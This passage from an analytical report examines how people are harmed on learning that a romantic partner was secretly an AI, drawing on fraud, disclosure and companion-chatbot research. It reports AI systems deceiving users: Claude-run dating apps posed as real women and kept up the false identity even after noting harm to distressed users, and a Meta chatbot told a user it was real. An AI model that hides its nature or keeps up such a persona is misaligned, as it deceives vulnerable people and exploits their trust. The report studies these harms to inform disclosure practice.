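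Most of these studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether depression came before or after the fraud. Depressed or lonely people may be easier to defraud. Few studies recorded suicide or suicidal thoughts, though research on older people in South Korea linked fraud to a higher risk of suicide.

Bai and colleagues conclude that betrayal and emotional manipulation matter more than the amount lost, but the evidence for this is uneven. The two Spanish surveys they cite suggest that the amount matters little. However, those surveys measured health and quality of life, and the review lists no measure of betrayal in either. Only two of the 21 studies reviewed dealt specifically with romance scams. One was Whitty and Buchanan's, and the other had 19 participants.

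### Disbelief and rereading

When the police told a woman whom Whitty and Buchanan call Judy that she had been deceived, she first thought they had the wrong person. Other victims accepted the facts but could not imagine anyone except the man in the photographs writing the messages. Lucy wondered whether he had begun the correspondence and a criminal had later taken over his account. Rose, who had kept pictures of the man she thought she was writing to in her house for a year, knew that a stranger had probably written the emails, but she still saw the man in the pictures when she read them.

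People are likely to show similar disbelief about an AI, though no study has documented it. Graham would have some grounds for disbelief, because a real woman appeared on his video call, and on the apps that ran on Claude, the women who appeared on calls could also send messages. He could decide that she had written the messages about his wife, and he has no evidence available that would prove him wrong.

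There is direct evidence that some people reread what they received after learning that AI was used. Mara did, as did some recipients of AI-written apologies and cards. Mara found an explanation in the old message. Rereading does not always loosen the attachment, though, and Rose stayed attached to the invented man by doing it.

### Humiliation and self-blame

Shame is among the best-documented reactions to fraud. Most of the victims Whitty and Buchanan interviewed blamed themselves, and the few people they told often blamed them too. The daughter of one victim, Jane, asked how she could spend money on a stranger when she could have bought each of her children a house. Another woman had cut off a close friend who warned her about the scam, and was then too ashamed to admit the friend had been right, so she lost someone who might have comforted her.

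Self-blame may also slow recovery. Whitty and Buchanan cite research on other traumas, such as rape, which found that people who blamed themselves had more symptoms and recovered less well. Embarrassment also leads victims to under-report romance scams, according to *The Mental Health Impacts of Internet Scams* (Balcombe, 2025), so researchers may seldom meet the most ashamed victims.

Some of Lennart Ante's interviewees felt "duped" by matches who had used AI, which suggests that people can also feel humiliated when a real person sends them AI-written messages. Whether they feel as humiliated when there was no person at all is still conjecture.

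### Fear about what they had confided

Victims of romance fraud have usually told a criminal where they live and work, and Whitty and Buchanan suggest that some feared the criminal would turn up. Sharing intimate images caused worse distress. One victim, Judy, had undressed on a webcam and afterwards felt that a whole gang of men had been watching and laughing, which she compared to gang rape.

Users of the 2026 dating apps also had reason to worry about what they had disclosed. 凤凰网科技 reports that in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users revealed a serious illness or extreme distress. Claude noted the potential harm in its internal reasoning but continued the conversation under its false identity. Their disclosures had reached both the studio and an AI company that the users did not know was involved.

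No account shows how any of these users felt when they learned this, so any fear is conjecture. Fear would be reasonable, though, because the studio is still unnamed and users cannot ask an unknown company to delete what it holds.

### Grief for someone who never existed

Many of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees described the end of the relationship as a death. Judy, a widow, could make the comparison from experience. She went through disbelief and then despair at her own stupidity, and said that getting really angry pulled her out of it. Ordinary catfishing can cause a similar loss. In The Daily Dot's *Man Says Long-Distance Girlfriend Catfished Him* (2026), a man deceived for nearly two years said, "I imagined my entire life with someone who isn't even real."

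Two ideas from bereavement research help to describe this loss. *Total pain in the indirect victims of the desaparecidos*, a study of relatives of people who were forcibly disappeared, explains both. The psychologist Pauline Boss uses "ambiguous loss" for an unclear loss, such as that of a missing person who is still constantly on the family's mind. The gerontologist Kenneth Doka uses "disenfranchised grief" for grief over a loss that other people do not recognise.

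Disenfranchised grief, which other people do not recognise as legitimate, describes the loss of an invented partner better than ambiguous loss does. The relatives of a missing man do not know whether he is alive, but Graham knows that Tessa, as he pictured her, never existed. His children may well ask how he can mourn her. Rose's sister asked her much the same question, and Rose said that nobody understood this part of it. Her counsellor could not help either.

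People can grieve for AI. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes users who felt an "emotional void" after a government policy against AI services that foster emotional dependence took effect in July. But these users had known their partners were AI, and they were grieving the loss of access to them. Graham would lose his belief that Tessa had ever cared about him, perhaps while the app was still running. Grief is likely after such a discovery, but the evidence for it comes from cases of fraud by humans.

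### Attachment that outlasts the truth

Two of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees would have paid to continue a relationship they knew was false. The police had already told one of them, a heterosexual man, that his girlfriend was a male criminal. He was angry, but he missed the person the criminal had created. Another interviewee, Lucy, still had the photographs on her phone and felt that her current partner could not compare.

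The attachment can also move to someone else. Rose traced the real man in the stolen pictures and sent him romantic emails, though he was not interested. Other victims fell in love with the police officers who had broken the news kindly. A user of the 2026 apps might look for one of the paid workers and find that she barely remembers him.

Victims can stay attached to a swindler after discovering the fraud, and swindlers exploit this. Many of the interviewees were defrauded again after learning the truth. In one case the criminal confessed to the scam and then claimed to have fallen in love with the victim during it. One woman bought a webcam for a man who had made this kind of confession, and said in a later interview that she intended to send him more money.

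A relationship with an AI could continue without further deception. An operator could label the persona as artificial and keep it running, or Graham could give his old messages to another chatbot and ask it to write as Tessa. Nobody has documented a deceived user continuing a relationship in this way. The closest evidence is a Reddit comment quoted in The Daily Dot's *Woman's viral Reddit post sparks debate*. A man wrote that he had texted for a month with a woman who used AI, and that after meeting her he preferred her texts.

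### Anger, relief and indifference

Fraud victims are often angry, but they seldom have anyone to confront. Jane thought that seeing the criminal in prison would help her more than getting her money back. Some other victims searched for the culprits online, found nobody and became more distressed. Subscribers who sued over hidden human chatters on OnlyFans at least had a company to take to court. Users of the Claude-run apps are worse off because they do not know who operated the apps. Small could direct her anger at ChatGPT, which agreed with her and apologised at length. Graham could do the same with Tessa if the app still worked, but any apology would come from the software that had deceived him.

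Some people may feel relieved, but this is conjecture. Relief is not among the emotions that Whitty and Buchanan list, though two interviewees thought the experience had made them wiser and harder. A man who had spent weeks wondering why a woman would not meet him might be glad to learn that the reason had nothing to do with him. Mara's remark that things "now made sense" comes closest to relief, but she had much less invested than Graham.

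The evidence for indifference is slightly better. According to Tait, the software company Norton reported in January 2026 that 67% of online daters worldwide were open to dating an AI chatbot. However, people who would knowingly date an AI may still mind being lied to about one. Emily Hart's creator said that many subscribers did not mind, but this is weak evidence too. Bai and colleagues reviewed an interview study of 52 British victims of computer crime, whose reactions ranged from severe trauma to making light of what had happened. Reactions to a concealed AI probably vary as widely.

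### Suspicion of real people

Discovery can also affect how someone treats the next person they meet. Bai and colleagues cite a survey that followed 21,803 people in China, in which fraud predicted a later fall in trust in other people generally. This is one of the few findings about change over time, though it covers all kinds of fraud. Some of the romance-fraud victims Whitty and Buchanan interviewed gave up on relationships, but most went on using dating sites other than the one where they had met the swindler, and two fell for another scam.

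The evidence on AI concerns suspicion among daters in general. The Advocate's *What is chatfishing* describes people who feel manipulated and no longer know whom to trust, but this is commentary, not a survey result. According to Scientific American, six in ten dating-app users in a 2025 Norton study believed they had seen at least one conversation written by AI. The magazine also cites a 2024 study in which people were only about 57% accurate at telling AI text from human text.

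With accuracy that low, many accusations will be false. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of every 1,000 messages on an app, and that readers were right 57% of the time about both kinds of message. They would correctly identify 57 of the AI's messages but wrongly suspect 387 of the 900 that people wrote, so nearly nine in ten of their suspicions would be wrong. The true share of AI messages is unknown, and a long conversation offers more clues than one message, so the actual rate of false suspicion could differ.

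Daters' own tests do not prove whether AI wrote a message. One Reddit user told a match that his messages sounded like AI and took the immediate change in his sentence structure as proof, but a person might also write differently after being accused. Jennifer, a 39-year-old quoted by Betches, wondered whether a robot had written the breakup text she received or whether the man was "just a robot". She ran the text through an AI detector, and the result fitted her suspicion. He had boasted of using AI at work, so she may have been right, but such tools make mistakes.

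Some of the people harmed by false accusations write stiffly, for example because they are using a second language. A shy man who is told he sounds like a bot may well turn to a chatbot to sound more natural. No one knows how often this happens or how many promising matches end because of a false accusation.

### Who is hit hardest?

In a questionnaire answered by more than 1,000 people, those with strong romantic beliefs who idealised their partners were the most likely to fall for online dating scams, according to Medical Xpress' *Victims of online dating scams feel doubly traumatized* (2012). It is plausible that they would also take discovery harder, but the questionnaire result does not show this.

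KSL reports that Americans over 60 accounted for more than half of the romance-scam losses the FBI recorded in 2025. They may have more savings to lose and less time to rebuild them. But if the amount lost is a poor guide to distress, we can't conclude from these losses that older victims suffer more than younger ones.

The strongest evidence of special vulnerability concerns people with brain injuries. All 20 clinicians and service providers questioned in *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* had seen serious psychological effects in scam victims with such injuries. Clients who could not accept the truth often went back to the same scammer, and one man still half believed the story after many years. Many of these clients had psychological difficulties before the scam. Milder cases are probably missing, because professionals mostly see people who need help. Thongbue Wongbandue,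 a stroke survivor who died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot, belonged to a similar group, but he never learned the truth.

How well victims cope may depend as much on what happens after discovery as on who they are. Martina had been close to suicide but coped best of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees, and she improved after telling her children, some of whom supported her. Confiding in people who responded badly did more harm than keeping quiet. Victims whom the police had approached generally found the officers kind, but police mostly dismissed those who reported the crime themselves. Graham learned the truth alone from a news story, and his children don't know about Tessa.

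### Does it help that it was only a machine?

Learning that a partner was an AI might hurt less in some respects than learning that a person had been deceiving you. Judy's worst thought was of men laughing at her, and a user who learns that no person was there may be spared it. Nobody set out to charm Graham in particular, and no rival or cruel stranger was enjoying his trust. Users of the 2026 apps could not fully rely on that comfort, though, because they could not know which messages a worker had read.

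Some victims of human swindlers have taken comfort in the person behind the deception. One of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees believed that the swindler had come to have real feelings for her. She was probably wrong, but a person could have such feelings. Someone who thinks that software has no feelings cannot excuse it in this way. Victims of an AI may also find it harder to replace their false picture of the partner with a true one. Martina's children told her to imagine an unpleasant stranger whenever she thought of her lost partner, which helped her let him go. Graham has no such stranger to imagine, because the partner was a program with a studio behind it.

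Shame could also be worse. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults who knew their companions were AI, quotes people who were embarrassed anyway. One felt ashamed of "talking to a bot" after watching videos that mocked people who do. Another kept the relationship secret, and a third partly wished it had never happened. Someone who didn't know their partner was an AI might escape this stigma because they never chose a machine. Or they might feel foolish both for trusting a stranger and for not noticing that it was software.

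A direct test would take people who had become attached to the same partner and tell some that a person had written the messages and others that an AI had. Half of them would be lied to again, when they might already be grieving, so ethics committees are unlikely to approve such a test except as a brief, mild experiment.

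## Does it matter when people are told?

Graham learned in the ninth week that software wrote Tessa's messages. If he had read this on the sign-up page, he could have closed the page and lost nothing. If he had found out early in the second week, he would have wasted some money on credits, but he could have kept the story of his wife's last months to himself. By the ninth week he had already told that story, and he could only reconsider what telling it had meant.

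The earlier people learn that a partner is an AI, the more they can do with the information. Before contact, they can decide whether to begin, and many would rather have a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this preference in choices about empathy. During contact, they can decide how much more to confide or spend. By the time a bond has formed, they have already made most of these decisions.

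A business has a reason to delay disclosure. In the sales-call experiment by Luo and colleagues, telling customers about the chatbot later in the process reduced sales less than telling them at the start.

### What a label changes

In most of the research, people know, or think they know, who wrote a message by the time they read it. In a label experiment, researchers show people the same or similar messages but tell some that a person wrote them and others that an AI did.

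In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people recruited online to describe a complicated situation in their lives. Each person later received a reply from either another participant or Bing Chat, then Microsoft's chatbot. Each reply was labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and some of the labels were false. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies, but labelling a reply as AI made them feel less heard, whoever had written it.

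cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course, reanalyses the study's public data from 455 participants. On a seven-point scale, people felt heard at 5.81 on average under the human label and 5.13 under the AI label. That is an effect size (d) of 0.49, meaning that the gap is about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers vary. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the human label would feel more heard about 64% of the time.

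Labelling a reply as AI made the least difference to how accurately people thought it had captured their situation, lowering that rating by 0.32 points. Readers who saw the label mostly still thought the reply had understood the facts, but their sense of connection to the writer fell by 0.93 points. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people felt about equally heard by an AI labelled as an AI and a person labelled as a person, because the quality of the AI's replies roughly made up for the label.

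*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, and the studies varied only whether replies were labelled as human or AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

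In the first of these studies, participants were told whether their partner was an AI or another participant, described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for an answer. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that the label originally had an effect of 0.34 on perceived empathy and 0.43 on a measure of mutual warmth and trust. Zhao repeated the study with a different model and 272 participants and found effects of 0.47 and 0.37, so the result held up and is moderate in size.

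Telling people that a human helped write an AI's message may not improve their reaction much. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found advice labelled as human more empathic than advice labelled as AI (d = 0.27), but they rated advice credited to both a human and an AI no higher than advice credited to AI alone. A dater who admits to using a chatbot might likewise get little credit for their own contribution, though people want different things from someone they are dating than from a doctor.

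### Fifteen minutes of friendship

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying a relationship. In the study, 492 university students in Germany each spent about fifteen minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a partner of the same gender. They believed the exchange was live, but the partner's answers had been written weeks earlier, some by real students and some by PaLM 2, a Google model, writing as six invented students. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness.

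When the researchers presented every partner as human and the questions were personal, such as what the student valued most in a friendship, students felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48 out of 9) than to the real people (3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, which the researchers count as self-disclosure. Unlike an invented character, a real student has secrets to protect and so has reason to hold back with a stranger. In small talk, students did not feel reliably closer to either kind of partner.

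A second comparison, of 334 students who answered the personal questions, tested the effect of the label. Those who believed their partner was human rated their closeness at 4.17, and those who believed it was an AI rated it at 3.72, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The statistics do not support the claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", because the test of whether the AI's lead over real people shrank under the AI label was not significant (p = 0.155).

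### Expectation and loss

People in these experiments started with different expectations of their partner, and none had to give up an opinion they had already formed. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, these expectations took effect early. Closeness rose by 1.21 points during the exchange under the human label and by 1.03 under the AI label. The final gap was 0.45 points, so more than half of it, about 0.27 points, already existed after three warm-up questions about name, home and studies. Students who expected an AI then also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words in total against 198 for those who expected a human.

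A label experiment therefore compares people who invested different amounts from the beginning, whereas a person who finds out late has already invested. Finding out late can bring shame at not having noticed and regret over things confided, and a reader who sees the label in time has no cause for either. Graham's loss could therefore be far greater than half a standard deviation. On some measures it could also be smaller, because Graham has nine weeks of good conversations to weigh against the discovery, while someone reading a single reply from a stranger has little to go on except the label.

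One result from Rubin and colleagues more closely resembles discovering that an AI was involved. Among participants told that a human wrote their reply, those who suspected more AI help found the reply less empathic. Their suspicion may have lowered their opinion of the reply, or they may have become suspicious because it seemed cold. Zhao looked for a similar pattern in the smaller sample but did not reliably find one.

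### Reminders during the conversation

A notice at the start protects only people who read it, believe it and keep it in mind. The notice above Thongbue Wongbandue's chat with Big sis Billie scrolled out of sight within a few messages. A commentary in Undark (2025) therefore argues that chatbots in emotionally sensitive conversations should frequently remind users that they are talking to an AI with clear limits. Some lawmakers have set intervals for such reminders.

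Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, object to mandatory reminders in an opinion paper from February 2026. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence does not currently support the assumption behind such reminders, that people grow attached because they forget they are talking to a machine. Campos-Castillo added that some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them. For these users, a reminder repeats the reason they felt safe. The two researchers also warn that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

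They do not want to abolish reminders, which they think can be useful in some contexts if the wording and timing are right, and they call for research on both (Michigan State University, 2026).

Two experiments support part of their argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested notices that appeared before a chat with an AI. Of the 509 participants who saw no notice, 98% knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, so a notice could have added little to what they knew. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, students grew closer to a partner even when they believed it was an AI. But both studies involved one short session. Neither tested what happens when an app interrupts a lonely person every few hours for months, and the warning about distress remains a hypothesis.

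The argument also applies to people who use declared AI companions. A "reminder" from Tessa's app in the second week would have told Graham something he didn't know. Reminders are probably most useful when a character contradicts its own label, as Billie did, because a user who has just read "I'm real" needs the correction then, not on the download page. A service that wanted to avoid reminding users who already know could occasionally ask users who they think is writing and correct only those who are wrong.

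### What happened at Koko

A much-quoted claim about learning late comes from Koko, a mental health service whose users write supportive messages to one another. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had provided support to about 4,000 people using GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, a user who wanted to help someone could ask the model to draft a reply, then edit it, send it or reject it. The test produced about 30,000 messages in a few days.

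Morris reported that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones people had written alone, and that response times fell by half. He then wrote that the approach stopped working when people learned a machine had helped write the messages, and that simulated empathy felt "weird, empty". Read literally, this means that thousands of people took comfort from the messages, then found out about the machine and lost that comfort.

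After a public outcry, Morris said that readers had misunderstood. He told Vice (*Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling*, 2023) that users had known from the start, because Koko explained the bot when they joined and each message carried the note "written in collaboration with kokobot". He told Gizmodo that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team, who had begun to recognise the messages that helpers had sent almost unedited and found them formulaic.

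If this is right, Koko did not test late disclosure. Recipients gave high ratings to messages that carried a notice, and it was the staff who found the empathy hollow. It is less clear how many recipients understood the notice. A chatbot guided users through the whole service, so they could easily have thought "in collaboration with kokobot" described how the message was delivered. Koko's page also promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you".

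The dispute over consent depended partly on the same facts. Morris argued that the test would have been exempt from formal consent rules because it involved no deception, collected no identifying information and was not meant for publication. No ethics board reviewed it. Luke Stark, of Western University in Ontario, objected that researchers should not deceive vulnerable people without good reason, which presupposes the deception that Morris denied. Other critics' objections did not assume deception. The ethicist Arthur Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, said that people with mental health problems require clear consent and that users should have learned that the tool was experimental. A note attached to a message cannot meet this requirement, because someone in distress reads it only after asking for help and receiving an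 experimental form of it.

### Learning the truth after the conversation

Experimenters who deceive volunteers normally debrief them, telling them the truth at the end. Every such study therefore includes a small case of late disclosure, but researchers seldom measure its effects.

Kleinert and colleagues' analysis included 166 students who had believed an AI's answers came from a person. The researchers collected data from 3 March to 12 June 2024 and debriefed participants by email two weeks after they finished, so the first students waited nearly four months to learn the truth. The paper does not report how any of the 166 reacted.

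In the debriefing for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, volunteers learned that the study was about romance scams and that an ethics board had approved the deception. The questions that followed did not cover whether they felt hurt or would miss the partner.

Two studies from 2026 delayed disclosure more systematically, though participants in both knew they were talking to an AI. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people chatted with an AI called Day without knowing that it followed particular conversational strategies. Interviewers asked how participants understood the conversations before revealing the strategies in stages, because people who know the truth tend to revise their account of what they thought earlier. A study of people who learn late that their partner was an AI would also need to record their views before telling them.

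*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) allows a rough comparison between learning earlier and learning later. All participants received advice from a manipulative chatbot with a hidden incentive, but only one group used an interface that exposed the chatbot's tactics. At the end, the researchers told both groups about the incentive. The group that had used the interface still rated the advice lower than the other group did on all five repeated items, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. People who learned only at the end kept some of their trust in advice they now knew was self-serving.

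Timing may not be the whole explanation, because the interface also gave people more detail than the debriefing did. Trust in AI generally fell in both groups. The researchers attribute this to meeting a manipulative agent, but being told about the manipulation may also have contributed.

### What survives a correction

A false impression can outlast the evidence for it. In an experiment published in 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers, and then told them the scores were made up. Students given high scores still rated their ability at the task higher than students given low scores rated theirs. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how such impressions persist. One likely reason for the effect is that people come up with explanations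 for a result, such as a talent for reading character, and keep believing them after the result is withdrawn.

Over nine weeks, Graham may have concluded that Tessa was loyal because she had been through a divorce, or that he was better company than he had thought. News that software wrote the messages contradicts the first belief but not the second, which he may keep or abandon along with everything else. Feelings about a partner can also persist after someone learns who wrote the messages, as they did for Rose, the fraud victim who still pictured the man in the photographs.

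People may have good reason to keep valuing some of the exchange after learning that their partner was an AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite a study in which people benefited emotionally from talking about their feelings for 25 minutes, whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI. Graham might also have benefited from putting his wife's death into words, whoever received them. But the study did not change anyone's belief afterwards, so it can't show whether the benefit would last once people found out.

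### What a careful notice would contain

Suppose a dating company chooses, or is required, to tell its users what it has done. The statement "Some profiles may have used automated features" would be true but nearly useless. Graham would not know whether it applied to Tessa, and if he wanted to keep believing in her, he could easily decide that it did not.

A better notice would name the profile and identify which parts of the exchange involved a person. It might begin, "Tessa was not a real member. Software wrote her messages to you, except for eleven that a paid worker sent. The same worker appeared on your video call on 9 May." If the company's records cannot show who wrote what, the company should admit that in the notice, because otherwise Graham will keep searching the old messages for her.

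The notice should also explain what the persona was for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. Graham needs to know that the app charged for messages and that its instructions moved every user through the same stages. This is unpleasant to read, but it gives him an explanation for being convinced other than his own stupidity. The 1975 experiment suggests that the notice should also tell him he may keep feeling that Tessa was real, and that this is common.

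The company should then tell Graham what data it holds about him and what he can do about it. Participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* could ask questions, withdraw their data or keep a copy. Graham might want all his messages deleted, or he might want to keep them because they contain the only account he ever wrote of his wife's illness. The company should not delete the conversation before he has chosen. It should also offer a refund and a telephone number that a person answers.

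The notice should not come from Tessa. An apology in her voice would admit the deception but also continue it, and swindlers have used confessions to start a second fraud. The notice also should not ask for bank details or link to a payment page, because criminals would soon imitate it.

The company should also keep proof of what it sent, because users' memories are not enough to establish who knew what and when. In the experiment on notices, 29.5% of people who had seen no AI label remembered seeing one, and about a fifth of those who had seen the statement of persuasive intent could not correctly recall it.

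### A study that would isolate timing

Outside an experiment, comparing people who learned early with people who learned late would be misleading. Those who learn late have usually talked with the AI more and grown closer to it, and they may have been lonelier to begin with. An experiment would have to randomly assign when people are told and keep the AI and the wording of the notice the same for everyone.

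A study of timing would need at least four groups. The first knows from the start that the partner is an AI and talks to it for four weeks. The second believes the partner is a person and learns the truth after four weeks, when the conversations end. Both groups lose the partner on the same day, so the loss alone cannot explain a difference between them. The third group learns after one week of ordinary contact. The fourth also learns after one week, but by then has exchanged as many messages as the second group does in four. If the fourth group reacts like the second, how much people have shared matters more than how long they have been talking.

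To test whether timing matters, researchers would measure how close people feel to the partner just before telling them it is an AI. They would then have to measure shame, grief, regret about confiding, and willingness to trust a new acquaintance at fixed intervals after each person is told, such as a day, a month and six months. If they measured everyone on one date, people told in the first week would have had three more weeks to recover than people told in the fourth.

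Zhao calculated that detecting an effect of 0.3 between two groups takes about 175 people in each, so four groups would need about 700. Almost a third of the volunteers in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* withdrew. At that rate, the researchers would have to recruit just over 1,000 people to end up with 700.

Such a study could be ethical only in a mild form. Volunteers would agree beforehand that the researchers might withhold some facts until later. The contact would be friendly and not romantic, and emotionally fragile people could not take part. These limits would exclude many of the people likely to suffer most, and the results would probably underestimate the harm to someone like Graham.

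Researchers could learn something sooner by adding questions to debriefings they already have to carry out. Kleinert and colleagues were writing to their 166 deceived students anyway. With almost no extra effort, they could have asked how the students felt about the news, and asked again a month later.

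## Does the harm come from the deception or from the relationship itself?

Graham might suffer because an operator lied to him, or because he grew attached to software that could never meet him in person. If the lie causes the harm, labeling the partner as an AI would prevent most of it. If the attachment causes it, people who always knew their partner was an AI would probably suffer too, and a label would do little to help them.

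### Four kinds of relationship

One way to tell whether the harm comes from the deception or from the relationship itself is to sort relationships by whether the partner is a person or an AI and whether the user knows the truth about the partner.

| | The user knows the truth | The truth is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a person | Ordinary dating and friendship: how much people suffer when an honest relationship ends | Romance fraud and undercover policing: what deception does when somebody real was there |
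| Partner is an AI | Declared AI companions: what attachment to software does without a false identity | Concealed AI partners such as Tessa: both at once, with very little direct evidence |

"Hidden" means something different in each row. A romance swindler hides his identity, whereas Tessa's operator hid that she was an AI. Tessa's case also fits the box above hers a little, because a paid worker posed as her on the video call.

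Suppose a survey found average distress of 7 out of 10 among people who had discovered a concealed AI partner, and 4 out of 10 among people who had lost a declared companion. We could not conclude that the deception caused three points of distress and the relationship caused the other four, because different people end up in each group. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes typical users of Replika, a popular companion app, as people who want more company, have few friends offline or are going through a hard time. Graham, by contrast, wanted a woman he could eventually meet. People who would be horrified to love an AI seldom download Replika, so the users of declared companions include few of the people whom discovery would hurt most. The deceived group may also have lost money, which would raise its distress score further.

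Assigning people to the groups at random would deal with those differences, but it would not isolate the effect of the deception. The label experiments suggest that people who think a partner is an AI hold back from the start, so Graham's nine weeks could not have been the same in every other respect without the lie.

The deception and the relationship may also multiply each other's effects. A lie from someone whose messages Graham ignored would not have hurt him, and the end of an openly artificial friendship might have made him a little sad. If the lie hurts because he was attached, the pain can't be divided between the two causes, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. We can still use the comparison to check whether a particular harm ever occurs without concealment, or without an AI.

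### Four weeks with a chatbot

The largest early experiment on declared AI came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation, making nine conditions. Participants either chose their own topics, received a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for) or received a daily impersonal one.

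Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Dependence meant feeling they needed the chatbot and being distressed without it. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may have talked more because of it.

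The assigned conditions give firmer but mixed evidence. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who conversed freely. At average levels of use, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but these advantages faded among heavy users. Because participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, the trial tested the effects of regular contact with an AI more than the effects of loving one.

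A British trial came closer to varying the relationship itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They assigned 2,028 adults to different strengths, and each adult talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The effects depended on both the strength and repeated contact. Every participant talked to an AI, so mistaking an AI for a person cannot explain such differences in the effects.

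In another experiment, 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the students did and improved people's mood more than the diary, but had no more effect on loneliness than the diary did. UBC does not specify what the students were told about Sam. The result separates the effect of having an AI partner from the effect of concealment only if they knew Sam was an AI. In a review of the research, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) adds that the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

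AI companions may relieve loneliness, but only briefly. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session, and less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. De Freitas notes that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The analysis corrected for the many users who dropped out, but a survey cannot rule out that some had turned to the AI because they were already losing contact with people.

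### Grief when Replika changed

The clearest harm to users of companions declared to be AI comes from losing them. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users the day before began answering advances with "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks before and after. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while posts of all kinds rose from 93 to 374. Mentions of mental health problems became five times as common but remained rare, rising from 4 posts (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classed as sad. Of these, 65 expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. Angry people post more, so these counts don't measure how the average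 user felt.

Some users describe strong reactions to losing an AI companion. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* reports a study of 29 people who had chosen Replika's romantic setting. A 36-year-old man cried every night for seven to ten days and felt that he had lost her. Many blamed the developers and thought of the companion as a fellow victim. A 62-year-old man said the emotional connection seemed real "even though intellectually I know she is an AI". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also describes users who compare such losses to losing a person.

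These users already know their partner is an AI, but discovering something else about it can hurt them too. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update to their companion and rate how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100. The average was 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion became better at language, and 40 if it could now talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and be deeply in love with over 600 of them. Graham would have to absorb the same fact about Tessa's software, as well as the fact that she was software. However, these users were reacting to an imagined update, and an average of 40 suggests that many would hardly have mourned.

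### People who are glad of an AI partner

Many people who know their partner is an AI describe the relationship as good for their lives. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. Of these posts, 25.4% described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2%, emotional dependency in 9.5%, avoidance of real relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%.

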